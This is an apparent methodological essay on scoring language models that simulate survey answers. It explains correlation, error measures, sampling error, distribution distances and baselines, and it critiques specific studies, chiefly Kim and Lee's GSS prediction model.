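The Pearson correlation, $r$, measures how close the pairs come to lying on a straight line:

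$$r = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})(\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2 \, \sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}}$$

where a bar marks an average. It is 1 if all the pairs lie on a rising line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Any rising line will do, including one on which every prediction is wrong. Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, applies the same formula to the ranks of the shares, so it depends only on their order.

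A calibration plot puts the predicted share on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical one. Perfect predictions lie on the diagonal. Researchers can summarize the plot by fitting a line, observed = $a + b$ × predicted. If the predictions are right on average at every level, the intercept $a$ is 0 and the slope $b$ is 1. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together, and a slope below 1 means they are too spread out.

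### High correlations with large errors

Suppose the observed shares for five questions are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. The table compares three sets of predictions.

| Predicted shares (%) | Correlation | MAE, in points | Within 5 points | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1 | −10 |
| 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 1 | 12 | 20% | 2 | −50 |
| 13, 27, 53, 67, 93 | 0.995 | 3 | 100% | 0.99 | 0 |

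The predictions in the top row are all 10 points too high. They correlate perfectly with the observed shares, but none is within 5 points. The bottom row has by far the most accurate predictions and the lowest correlation.

The average squared error shows what correlation leaves out. With $s_y$ and $s_{\hat{y}}$ for the standard deviations of the observed and predicted shares,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2 = (\bar{\hat{y}} - \bar{y})^2 + (s_{\hat{y}} - s_y)^2 + 2\,s_{\hat{y}}\,s_y\,(1-r)$$

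The first term is large when predictions are too high or too low overall, as in the top row. The second is large when their spread is wrong, as in the middle row. Correlation affects only the third term. To tell whether 40% or 50% of adults support a policy, a researcher needs all three terms to be small.

MAE also doesn't show whether the errors are mostly in one direction, though the intercept can. The percentage within a margin doesn't measure how far the other predictions miss. This is how it could stay almost the same while the MAE rose when Kim and Lee removed whole modules of related questions.

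The slope of the fitted line depends on whether the predicted or observed shares are on the horizontal axis. The two slopes multiply to $r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the predicted and observed shares. If the predictions are right on average and $r$ is 0.68, the slope is 1 with the predicted shares on the horizontal axis and 0.46 with the observed shares on that axis. A reader of the second plot could wrongly conclude that the predictions are too close to the middle.

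Kim and Lee report correlations, MAEs and the percentages of predictions within a margin, but no slopes or intercepts. Their recalibration step could have changed both, so readers would learn little from a slope or intercept without knowing which data Kim and Lee used to fit that step.

### Following one question over time

A correlation across thousands of questions mostly reflects differences between the questions. Nearly everyone agrees with some statements and hardly anyone with others, and these differences are usually much larger than the change in any one answer from year to year. In this invented example, a model gets both trends backwards:

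| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A, observed | 20% | 24% | 28% |
| Question A, predicted | 28% | 24% | 20% |
| Question B, observed | 80% | 76% | 72% |
| Question B, predicted | 72% | 76% | 80% |

The correlation is −1 for each question but 0.97 across all six pairs, because the model correctly places question B far above question A.

A model can reach a correlation of 0.98 without any information about how opinion changes. Suppose questions' average shares have a standard deviation of 25 points, and each question's share varies around its own average with a standard deviation of 5 points. Predicting each question's long-run average every time would then give a correlation of 0.98 and an MAE of about 4 points. These standard deviations are invented, but the resulting scores are very close to those of Kim and Lee's retrodictions. Their scores alone therefore aren't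 evidence that the model tracks changes in opinion. Comparisons with trend lines and with other organizations' polls, covered in the next section, are more informative.

A per-question correlation would address this more directly. Kim and Lee define one, calculated across the years in which the GSS asked a question, and list it among their reported measures. But all the correlations they publish combine many questions, so the paper doesn't show how well the model tracks answers to a typical question over time.

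Many of the 1,317 questions in the retrodiction test have too few hidden years to give a useful correlation. There are 525 with only two, and a correlation over two years is always 1 or −1 if both sets of numbers change. Another 218 have three. The remaining 574 have about twelve on average, enough for a rough estimate.

A model can have a high per-question correlation and still get the size of a change wrong. If support rises from 30% to 60% and the predictions rise in step from 44% to 47%, the correlation can still be 1. A benchmark could avoid this by comparing changes directly, for example by reporting the average error in the predicted change between two surveys.

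### Results for the three tasks

Kim and Lee's results for population shares are as follows:

| Task | Correlation | Within 1 point | Within 3 points | Within 5 points | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | above 0.98 | 29.7% | 74.0% | 91.9% | 99.3% |
| Retrodiction | above 0.98 | 17.6% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 94.6% |
| Unasked opinion prediction | 0.68 | 3.3% | 10.8% | 17.5% | 34.3% |

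Imputation and retrodiction both have correlations above 0.98, but the proportion of predictions within 3 points of the observed share differs by 23 percentage points. Errors can be sizeable even with a correlation of 0.98 when the shares vary widely. If observed shares are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, their standard deviation is 29 points, and the errors can still have a standard deviation of almost 6 points after a straight-line correction. With a correlation of 0.68, the standard deviation of the errors is 21 points.

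Kim and Lee acknowledge that correlations may overstate how useful the predictions are in practice. They also conclude from the correlations above 0.98 that the predictions can be "reliably used for trend estimation and correlational analysis". The conclusion about trends doesn't follow, because the correlations mix differences between questions with changes over time.

The imputation results are less impressive than they look because about nine tenths of the answers to the same question in the same year remain in the training data. With around 1,400 answers to a question, the share who agree among those nine tenths would usually be within 1 percentage point of the share among everyone. A researcher who only wanted the population share could estimate it directly from those answers. Imputation is more useful for predicting particular people's answers, or when the missing answers differ systematically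 from the others.

Retrodiction is a more demanding test of population shares. Half of the predictions are within 3 percentage points of the observed share, and about 5% are off by more than 10. The mean absolute error is 3.4 points for years between two training years, 4.6 for years before the earliest one and 4.9 for years after the latest. It is 5.1 points when the model has only one other year of answers to the question, and 4.7 when it has two.

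The overall MAE of 3.8 points mainly reflects questions that the GSS has asked often. The 574 questions with more than two training years account for 81% of the pairs, and the other figures imply that these questions have an MAE of about 3.5 points. Weighting every question equally would raise the overall MAE to roughly 4.3 points, which is a better guide for a researcher interested in a question chosen without regard to how often the GSS asked it.

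Errors of this size matter less for a large change than for a small one. A retrodiction could reveal a 30-point rise in support over several decades but miss the year it began. Predicted trends are also more accurate when the errors are similar from year to year. If every estimate for a question is 4 points too high, the predicted changes are exactly right. If the errors are independent, the error in a change is typically about 1.4 times as large as the error in a single share. Kim and Lee's published scores don't show how similar the errors are from year to year.

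The predictions for unasked questions are too inaccurate to replace a survey. Only 17.5% are within 5 points of the observed share, and 34.3% are within 10 points. If observed shares were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, random guesses from the same range would be within 5 points 10% of the time and within 10 points 19% of the time. The model therefore learns something from a question's wording, which also explains the correlation of 0.68, but rarely enough to produce a usable percentage.

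### Sampling error in the observed share

The observed share is an estimate from a sample, so even a perfect prediction of the population's opinion would differ from it. At the 95% level, the margin of sampling error for a share $p$ is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\text{deff} \times \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of people interviewed and deff is the design effect, the factor by which weighting and other features of the survey increase the variance. The margin is largest when $p$ is 50%.

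Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026) gives margins of error for the whole sample and for smaller groups. The design effects in the table come from comparing these margins with those for simple random samples of the same size. They are approximate because the published margins are rounded, and the one for all adults is slightly above the 1.8 mentioned earlier. The last column shows how large a model's error on a single question must be for the gap between the predicted and observed shares to exceed the margin four times in five.

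| Group | People interviewed | Published margin, in points | Margin for a simple random sample | Design effect | Error detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5,511 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 points |
| Hispanic adults | 880 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 6.7 points |
| Black adults | 554 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 7.9 points |
| Asian adults (English speakers) | 230 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 1.7 | 12.1 points |

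For Black adults, a 5-point gap between a prediction and the survey is no evidence that the prediction is wrong. The survey's 554 interviews with Black adults are only as informative as a simple random sample of about 320 people, so a benchmark that uses them can't reliably detect an error of less than about 8 points on a single question.

Averaging over many questions makes smaller errors detectable, but even a perfect model would have an MAE above zero because MAE ignores the signs of sampling errors, so they can't cancel. When shares are near 50%, a model that exactly predicted the population's true shares would have an MAE of about 0.7 points for all adults and 2.2 points for Black adults. Only 71% of its predictions for Black adults would be within 3 points of the survey result. If a benchmark reports a larger MAE for a minority group than for the whole population, the difference may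 therefore reflect the group's smaller sample as well as the quality of the model.

Researchers can correct for this by working with squared errors. If the sampling errors are independent of the model's errors, the average squared gap is the model's average squared error plus the average sampling variance. Suppose the square root of the average squared gap is 5 points for both all adults and Black adults. Subtracting the sampling variance before taking the square root leaves 4.9 points for all adults and 4.1 for Black adults, so the model is more accurate for Black adults in this example.

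Sampling error explains little of the error in Kim and Lee's retrodictions. Their test has about 1,360 answers per pair on average. Even with a design effect of 1.8, about 90% of perfect predictions would fall within 3 points of the observed share when opinion is evenly split. Only 50.6% of the model's predictions did. Sampling error should matter even less than this calculation implies, because the predicted and observed shares describe people from the same sample. If the GSS happened to interview too many liberals in one year, both shares would shift in the same direction. For the same reason, close agreement with the GSS doesn't rule out an error that the sample and the prediction share.

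Sampling error affects per-question correlations much more. Suppose the true share varies between years with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the survey's sampling error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A model that predicted the true share exactly every year would have a correlation of only about 0.55 with the survey results. When opinion on a question is stable, a low correlation may therefore be due more to sampling error than to the model's errors.

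Pew Research Center also warns that question wording and practical difficulties can introduce error or bias, which a larger sample would not remove.

### Questions with several options

One percentage describes the whole result when a question has two possible answers, but when it has more, a model can predict a combined share correctly and still get the individual shares badly wrong. For example, if 10% of people strongly agree and 40% agree, a prediction of 40% and 10% gives the correct total of 50% but greatly overstates how strongly people agree. Combining the answers into two categories, as Kim and Lee do, hides this error.

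Three common measures compare whole distributions. Let $P_k$ and $Q_k$ be the observed and predicted shares for option $k$. Total variation distance, the fraction of answers that would have to move, is half the sum of the gaps:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |P_k - Q_k|$$

For a yes-or-no question, it is simply the absolute error in the share.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

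$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they have no options in common.

Earth mover's distance, also known as Wasserstein distance, takes the order of the options into account. It is the smallest total distance that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If neighbouring options are one step apart, it equals

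$$\text{EMD} = \sum_k |F_P(k) - F_Q(k)|$$

where $F_P(k)$ and $F_Q(k)$ are the observed and predicted shares choosing option $k$ or any option before it.

Suppose a survey asks how worried people are about a problem, and two models predict the results:

| | Observed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Fairly worried | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Not very worried | 20% | 20% | 20% |
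| Not at all worried | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Total variation distance | | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Earth mover's distance | | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Both models assign a fifth of the answers to the wrong option. Model A moves them from "very worried" to "fairly worried", while model B moves them to "not at all worried", at the opposite end of the scale. Total variation distance is the same for both models, but earth mover's distance is three times as large for model B. Jensen-Shannon divergence does not depend on the order of the options. It is also larger for model B, but only because "not at all worried" is a rarer answer than "fairly worried".

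Earth mover's distance suits scales like this one, although it treats the steps between options as equal. It is not meaningful for unordered options, such as political parties, for which total variation distance is easier to interpret.

Jensen-Shannon divergence can make poor predictions look good because it stays small until the distributions are very different. If 50% of people agree with a statement and a model predicts 60%, the divergence is 0.007. If the model predicts 70%, it is 0.03. Some researchers report 1 minus the divergence as a similarity score, which would be 0.99 for the 10-point error and 0.97 for the 20-point error.

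### Predictions that look good on one measure and bad on another

In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that two measures of the same simulated survey results conflicted. They had six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash, try to reproduce the results of a published survey of 20 cybersecurity staff who monitor computer networks for attacks. Each model generated ten simulated groups. Similarity based on Jensen-Shannon divergence was high, but a score based on chi-square divergence showed large mismatches for most models.

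Chi-square divergence divides each squared gap by the observed share:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_k \frac{(Q_k - P_k)^2}{P_k}$$

An error on a rare answer therefore counts much more than an equally large error on a common one. Suppose 60%, 38% and 2% of people choose three options, and a model predicts 50%, 38% and 12%. The similarity score based on Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.97, but the chi-square score used by Giarimpampa and colleagues, $1/(1+\chi^2)$, is 0.66, almost entirely because of the error on the option that 2% chose. The researchers explain their own results the same way, saying that the models reproduced the general shape of the distributions but predicted rare answers too often.

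However, 20 respondents are too few to show how rare those answers are. An answer that 5% of all such staff would give has a 36% chance of not appearing in the sample. Chi-square divergence is infinite if a model gives any weight to an answer that nobody chose. The margin of error for a share near 50% is about 22 points. The low chi-square scores may therefore partly reflect chance in the human sample, and the high similarity scores are weak evidence of accuracy.

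Giarimpampa and colleagues also compared the models with annual industry surveys from 2017 to 2025, leaving out 2020. Similarity to the human answers was low and changed little from year to year, and they conclude that the models did not track changes in practice. Better evidence for this is their observation that the generated answers remained largely stable across the years. Similarity can stay steady even when a model predicts a change perfectly. If the observed share rose from 40% to 60% while the predicted share rose from 60% to 80%, the gap would stay at 20 points.

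A predicted distribution can also be close to the observed one but rank the wrong option first. In *RADIUS*, Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026) propose reporting four measures together: whether the model identifies the most popular option, the correlation between the predicted and observed rankings of the options, total variation distance, and a statistical test of whether the two distributions differ. If the human answers don't clearly separate the top options, the model gets credit for choosing any of them. The researchers, who work at Amazon, tested the measures on more than 300 survey questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulating 1,000 people at a time.

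On a question about whether they limit how much sugar they eat, 57% of the human respondents chose the first answer, compared with 34% of the simulated ones. The model therefore got the majority answer wrong, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence was only 0.03. On a question about spending on big cities, the model ranked all three options correctly, but 98% of the simulated respondents chose the most popular one, compared with 58% of the human respondents.

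On the GSS questions, simulated people based on social survey data identified the most popular option 70% of the time. A baseline that drew answers from a bell-shaped distribution, without using the content of the question, did so 45% of the time. Yet the baseline's predicted shares were closer to the observed shares, with a total variation distance of 0.25 compared with 0.31, because the model assigned too many people to the leading answer. Which measure matters more depends on whether a researcher wants to know the most popular option or how many people support it.

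Łajewska and colleagues also reproduced a language model that another team had fine-tuned on survey answers, and tested it on the World Values Survey. Fine-tuning reduced total variation distance on 82.5% of the questions, but the model still ranked the wrong option first on 45.9% of those. On 21.4% of all questions, it ranked the wrong option first despite a total variation distance below 0.3. A distance below 0.3 allows an error of almost 30 points on a yes-or-no question, so the result is a good reason not to treat 0.3 as close agreement, as well as a reason to check the ranking.

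The statistical test in *RADIUS* is harder to use as a measure of accuracy because its result depends on the number of simulated people. In one example, the total variation distance between 4,907 human answers and 999 simulated ones was only 0.08, but the difference was statistically significant. With the same percentages from 100 simulated people, the difference would not have been significant. A researcher can make a model pass more often by generating fewer answers, so the size of the gap is more informative than its statistical significance.

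A prediction can have the right average and the wrong distribution. In their unpublished data on instant noodles, Moon and colleagues compared the models' answers with people's answers about how many packs they would buy under each of twelve promotions. They included an artificial prediction in which everybody buys the human average for that promotion. Its averages match the human averages exactly, so their correlation is 1, but its earth mover's distance from the human answers was 2.67 packs, worse than eight of the ten models.

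A baseline that ignored the promotions and used the combined distribution of all the human answers did better than every model. Its earth mover's distance was 0.64 packs, compared with 1.47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model by this measure. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, predicted the averages most accurately, with an error of 0.73 packs compared with Gemini's 1.43, but its earth mover's distance was larger, at 1.81.

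The baseline has a considerable advantage because it uses the human answers the models have to predict. The same 52 people also answered under all twelve promotions, so the combined distribution reflects their particular habits. For Llama 3.2 11B, Moon and colleagues report an earth mover's distance of 1.67 packs and an average error of 2.10, but earth mover's distance can't be smaller than the gap between two averages. The two figures can't have been calculated from the same answers in the same way, so small differences between the models are unreliable. The gap between the baseline and the best model is much larger, and it fits other evidence that prompted models' answers vary too little.

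## Baselines and ceilings: what a score should be compared with

Kim and Lee's scores look less impressive beside simple baselines. Their imputation AUC of 0.868 is only slightly higher than the 0.856 from matrix factorization, which doesn't read the questions. Their retrodicted population shares have an average error of 3.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 points for a trend line through each question's past results.

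A baseline is the score a simpler method gets on the same test. A ceiling is the best score any method could get, which is below perfect because people's answers are partly unpredictable and surveys contain errors. An accuracy of 78% is impressive if the baseline is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, because the model has made 80% of the possible improvement over the baseline. If the baseline is 77% and the ceiling is 95%, the model has made only about 6% of the possible improvement.

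### Matrix factorization and MICE

Matrix factorization gives each respondent and each question a list of numbers, 50 in Kim and Lee's version. It predicts an answer by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. With lists of two numbers, a respondent with (0.8, 0.3) and a question with (1.0, 0.2) would give 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.86, which is close to 1 and so predicts "agree". Training adjusts the lists until the results match the known answers as closely as possible. The method doesn't use the wording of the question or the year.

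Multivariate imputation by chained equations (MICE), the standard method in survey research, uses regressions to fill in missing answers. It starts with a guess for each one, then predicts the answers to each question from the answers to other questions and replaces the guesses with random draws from the predicted probabilities. It repeats this cycle until the results settle. Kim and Lee used the 40 most closely correlated questions as predictors, ran 15 cycles, and averaged five filled-in versions of the data.

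| Method | AUC, imputation | AUC, retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lee's model | 0.868 | 0.862 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.856 | 0.807 |
| MICE | 0.780 | 0.727 |

For imputation, the AUC of Kim and Lee's model is only 0.012 higher than that of matrix factorization, but matrix factorization gets slightly more individual answers right (78.4% compared with 78.3%). Most of the imputation score therefore comes from patterns in people's answers, which a method without a language model can also find. Kim and Lee say MICE or matrix factorization is adequate for scattered gaps in a fairly complete survey.

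MICE probably predicts better than its AUC suggests. Its random draws preserve the variation in the data, which helps later analysis but makes individual predictions noisier. In the standard version for yes-or-no questions, each draw is 0 or 1, so an average of five draws can take only six values. If people's chances of agreeing are spread evenly from 0 to 1, ranking people by their exact chances gives an AUC of 0.83, while ranking them by the average of five draws gives 0.78. The probabilities from the regressions would have been a fairer baseline.

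The AUC gap between Kim and Lee's model and matrix factorization is larger for retrodiction, at 0.055, but it may be weak evidence that the model is better at telling people apart. Pooled AUC also depends on how well a method estimates the popularity of each answer, which matrix factorization does badly. Its retrodicted population shares are off by 10.8 points on average, compared with 3.8 for the model, possibly because Kim and Lee's version of matrix factorization lacks the separate term for each answer's popularity that recommender systems usually include. Comparing AUCs within each question would show how much of the gap remains.

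In the retrodiction test where the model's AUC is 0.829, matrix factorization scores 0.728, so its AUC drops by more than twice as much as the model's. This fits the earlier explanation that the test includes questions with no answers from any other year, since matrix factorization can't learn anything about such questions. When Kim and Lee added features of the question's wording to matrix factorization, its AUC fell slightly, to 0.723.

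### GPT-4o and Gemini on the same survey

Kim and Lee also tested two chat models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on answers from the 2018 GSS. Every prompt gave 15 details about the respondent, such as ideology, party, age and income. Some prompts added the respondent's answers to ten other questions, chosen either at random or because they correlated most strongly with the target question.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
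|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lee's model, imputation | 78.7% | 0.813 |
| Kim and Lee's model, retrodiction | 72.3% | 0.764 |
| Kim and Lee's model, unasked questions | 67.2% | 0.725 |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 63.8% | 0.673 |
| GPT-4o, ten random answers added | 64.4% | 0.649 |
| GPT-4o, ten most correlated answers added | 70.3% | 0.714 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, demographics only | 65.5% | 0.659 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten random answers added | 65.6% | 0.661 |
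| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten most correlated answers added | 70.1% | 0.712 |

The chat models had much less information than Kim and Lee's model, which trains on most of the GSS data's roughly 210 answers per respondent. The prompts included ten at most. Choosing more relevant answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy by six points, to within two points of the trained model's retrodictions. A prompt with a hundred answers might have eliminated the difference, so the table doesn't establish that training is better than prompting when both have the same data.

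For unasked questions, the comparison unfairly favors GPT-4o. Kim and Lee call the two approaches roughly comparable because GPT-4o reaches 70.3% when prompted with the ten answers most correlated with the target question. But nobody can calculate those correlations for a question that hasn't been answered. The prompts that would also work for a new question reach 63.8% to 65.6%, slightly below the trained model's 67.2%.

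GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, so these results don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do. Kim and Lee report only accuracy and F1 for them, although the models were prompted for a confidence from 0 to 100, which could have been used to compute an AUC.

### Looking up what similar people answered

Neither of Kim and Lee's comparisons includes a simple baseline for individuals, the usual answer of people with the same demographics. *When Synthetic Users Fail*, published in July 2026, includes this baseline. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on ten GSS questions and on 16 World Values Survey questions from 63 countries. The prompts contained only demographic traits, which for the GSS included political views and party.

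The study used four baselines. The first always gives the most common answer to the question. The second, a lookup, gives the most common answer among people who share certain traits (for the GSS, education, race, sex and political views). If fewer than 20 people match, it uses a broader group. The other two, logistic regression and a random forest, learn from all the traits in the prompt. The researchers fitted the baselines to half of the respondents and tested them on people from the other half.

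On the GSS questions, the best language model and the lookup tied at 58.9%. The weakest model reached 49.6% and logistic regression 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the lookup was right for 38.8%, while the best language model reached 24.9% when it had to choose one answer and 27.7% when it gave a probability for each option.

Reversing the order of the answer options raised Haiku's accuracy on the GSS questions from 58.7% to 60.6%, which is above the lookup but still below logistic regression. The deficit on the World Values Survey is far too large to be explained by a change like this. Many of that survey's questions use ten-point scales, and part of the deficit comes from near misses. The best model's single answers were off by 1.83 scale points on average, compared with 1.74 for the lookup, so the model trails by much less on this measure than on accuracy.

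Some models also failed to return usable answers. When asked for probabilities, Llama 3.1 8B gave invalid replies 57% of the time on the GSS and 85% of the time on the World Values Survey. Counting the invalid GSS replies as wrong lowers its accuracy on that survey from 51% to 22%. A lookup always returns an answer, so leaving out invalid replies biases the comparison in the language model's favor.

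The baselines have a big advantage because they learn from thousands of human answers to the same question. The study therefore shows that a demographic prompt adds nothing for a researcher who already has such answers, but the prompt may still help with a new question, where a lookup is impossible. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, a copula, a conventional statistical model of how answers vary together, beat the best language model by about 0.08 to 0.12 on a composite score. The same limit applies to that result, because a copula also has to learn its patterns from human data.

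The language models did much better at predicting how a whole population's answers are distributed. On the GSS questions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human distribution was 0.056 to 0.090 when the models chose single answers and only 0.011 to 0.023 when they gave probabilities. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a divergence of 0.011 corresponds to an error of about 12 percentage points, and 0.023 to about 18, so the study's description of the probability results as "essentially the human distribution" is too generous.

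The study also has no baseline for these distributions, although it includes one for individuals. The GSS has asked most of the study's ten questions for decades, so the previous survey's results would be an obvious baseline. Opinion rarely moves by 12 points from one survey to the next, so that baseline would probably be more accurate than the model.

### A trend line through past results

Kim and Lee include such a baseline for population shares. For each question, they fitted a straight line to the shares in the training years and used it to estimate the share in the hidden year. If 40% agreed in 2006 and 48% in 2010, the line gives 44% for 2008 and 56% for 2014. A straight line can also give impossible shares, such as −12% for 1980 in this example, so Kim and Lee also tried a logistic curve, which stays between 0% and 100%.

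| Hidden years | Model, rank correlation | Model, average error | Logistic trend, rank correlation | Logistic trend, average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.982 | 3.8 points | 0.981 | 3.3 points |
| One training year for the question | 0.968 | 5.1 | none reported | none reported |
| Two training years | 0.965 | 4.7 | 0.945 | 5.5 |
| Nearest training year at least three years away | 0.971 | 4.7 | 0.959 | 5.0 |
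| Questions with volatile results | 0.960 | 4.5 | 0.959 | 4.2 |

These figures come from Kim and Lee's results table. The paper's text gives slightly different ones, including an overall error of 3.0 points for the trend line.

Overall, the trend line ranks the shares as well as the model does and has a smaller average error, without using any information about individuals. But its overall figure may leave out the 1,050 cases with only one training year, which would make its test easier. Kim and Lee's appendix says the method uses the question's average when there are fewer than two training years, but their text calls it inapplicable there. Leaving those cases out for the model too would lower its average error to about 3.6 points, still higher than the trend line's 3.3.

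The model does better than the trend line on questions with two training years but worse overall, so it must do worse on questions with more than two. Kim and Lee write only that the difference narrows on these questions. Researchers can use the trend line to fill in missing values in a long, regular series.

The model is more useful for the rest of the GSS, which has asked 60% of its questions only once and 17% only twice. One result can't define a trend, and a line through two results reproduces any sampling error in them. With two training years, the model's average error is 0.8 points smaller than the trend line's.

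With one year of training data, the natural baseline is to assume that opinion hasn't changed, but Kim and Lee don't report how accurate that assumption would be. Their table compares the model only with matrix factorization, which has an average error of 21.5 points. If the observed shares ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, predicting 50% every time would give an error of 25 points, so beating matrix factorization proves little. The model's error of 5.1 points is small, but it isn't clear how much of that accuracy comes from the stability of public opinion.

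Kim and Lee also say that their model outperforms every benchmark on volatile questions. It does so only on rank correlation, and by just 0.001. The trend line has a smaller average error, so there is no evidence here that the model follows rapid changes better than a smooth curve does.

### A scale from uniform guessing to a second sample

If a paper reports only a percentage improvement, readers can't tell how good its baseline was. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) introduced SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 survey questions with the answers of 22 American groups, such as Democrats or people with incomes below $30,000. They fine-tuned four open language models on Pew questions to predict each group's distribution of answers. They tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions and 133 from the GSS, measuring error by earth mover's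 distance.

The abstract says that fine-tuning reduces the gap between models and humans "by up to 46% compared to baselines", and the text specifies that the comparison is with the best baselines. The results for the Pew questions don't support that figure, since the reductions are 32% to 40% compared with the best prompt for the same model. The closest match to 46% is on a different measure. For Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning closed an average of 46.7% of the distance between the prompted model's error and the error expected from human sampling alone.

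Suh and colleagues also report two reference points that are more informative than the percentage. Giving every option the same probability produces an error of 0.178 on the Pew questions. Drawing a new sample from the original respondents and comparing it with the full group produces an error of 0.031. A perfect prediction would score roughly the same, because the survey itself has sampling error. The last two columns below show how far each model gets from the first error (0%) to the second (100%).

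| Model | Error, best prompt | Error, fine-tuned | Reduction | Position, best prompt | Position, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 39% | 3% | 49% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 40% | 5% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 37% | 17% | 56% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 32% | 27% | 57% |

Llama 3 70B has the smallest reduction but the best final result. The Llama 2 models improved by a larger percentage because they were barely better than uniform guessing when only prompted. All four fine-tuned models end up about halfway along the scale, so fine-tuning helps a lot but leaves errors three times as large as sampling error would produce. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much training data would reduce Mistral's error to 0.07, still more than twice the human figure.

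Suh and colleagues call the error from uniform guessing an upper bound, but some of the prompts produced larger errors. Predicting the survey's overall average for every group is a much stronger baseline. The human lower bound varies with the size of the group, from 0.012 for White respondents to 0.089 for Muslims, who made up less than 1% of respondents in one of the Pew surveys. An error of 0.1 would therefore be close to that bound for Muslims but far above it for White respondents.

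*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses a slightly different human reference, the difference between samples from two halves of the real respondents. Both samples contain sampling error, so this is a suitable standard for a simulated sample of the same size. A model that predicted the exact population percentages could do better than this standard.

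### Two surveys on the same question

Kim and Lee treat the agreement between the GSS and polls by other organizations as the "ceiling" for a model trained on GSS data. To measure it, they searched the Roper Center archive, which holds results from 17,828 surveys of American adults, and found 579 cases in which a GSS question and a similar Roper question were asked in the same year. The GSS and Roper shares had a rank correlation of 0.82 and differed by 11.2 percentage points on average.

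| Compared with Roper polls | Cases | Rank correlation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSS results, same year | 579 | 0.82 | 11.2 points |
| Model, years when the GSS asked the question | 579 | 0.81 | 11.3 |
| Model, years when it did not | 624 | 0.79 | 12.0 |

The model comes very close to the supposed ceiling, but the 11.2-point gap between the surveys is far too large for two good surveys asking the same question. If each had interviewed 1,000 to 1,400 people, sampling error would produce an average gap of only about 2 points. The surveys also differ in method, but much of the remaining gap probably comes from questions that don't really match.

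Kim and Lee selected pairs with similar wording and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether a "yes" to one question would generally imply a "yes" to the other. This is a weaker condition than the two questions meaning the same thing. Somebody who supports legal abortion for any reason would also support it after a rape, so that pair could pass, even though many more people agree with the second statement. Even close matches can be unreliable, since the model's own predictions for the two versions of the marriage question differ by more than nine points.

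Mismatched questions make the ceiling too easy to reach. A large gap due to wording makes smaller model errors hard to detect, because the squares of independent errors roughly add. If mismatches alone produce a gap of 11.2 points and the model adds an independent error of 4 points, the total is about $\sqrt{11.2^2 + 4^2} = 11.9$ points. The observed gap of 12.0 is therefore consistent with the error of 4 to 5 points that Kim and Lee found in their tests on GSS data, but also with an error of 6 points if the questions in the 624 cases match slightly better than those in the other 579.

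Even with identical questions, agreement between two surveys wouldn't be a strict ceiling. Both contain sampling error, so a model that predicted the population's true share would be closer to the Roper result, on average, than the GSS is. A better test would use fewer questions, all with identical wording and answer options, and include the nearest GSS result as a baseline. Without that baseline, a high correlation across many questions may only show that opinion was similar in neighbouring years.

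Individual questions provide better evidence about trends. For same-sex marriage, the model's estimates for the years before 2006 follow the gradual rise in support that other polls recorded from 1992. For busing, the policy of sending children to schools in other districts to reduce segregation, the GSS series ends in 1996, but the model's estimate for 2019 is close to a Gallup result from that year. The marriage example is more convincing because it covers many polls during a large change, while a single poll in 2019 can't show how opinion on busing changed after 1996. Kim and Lee show only four such examples, which they chose themselves.

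### How consistently people answer

People often answer the same survey question differently when asked again. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 participants answered the same questions two weeks apart. They repeated 80% of their answers to 150 GSS questions, 58% of their answers to a personality questionnaire and 53% of their choices in economic games. A model with 60% accuracy would therefore do poorly on the GSS questions but very well on the games.

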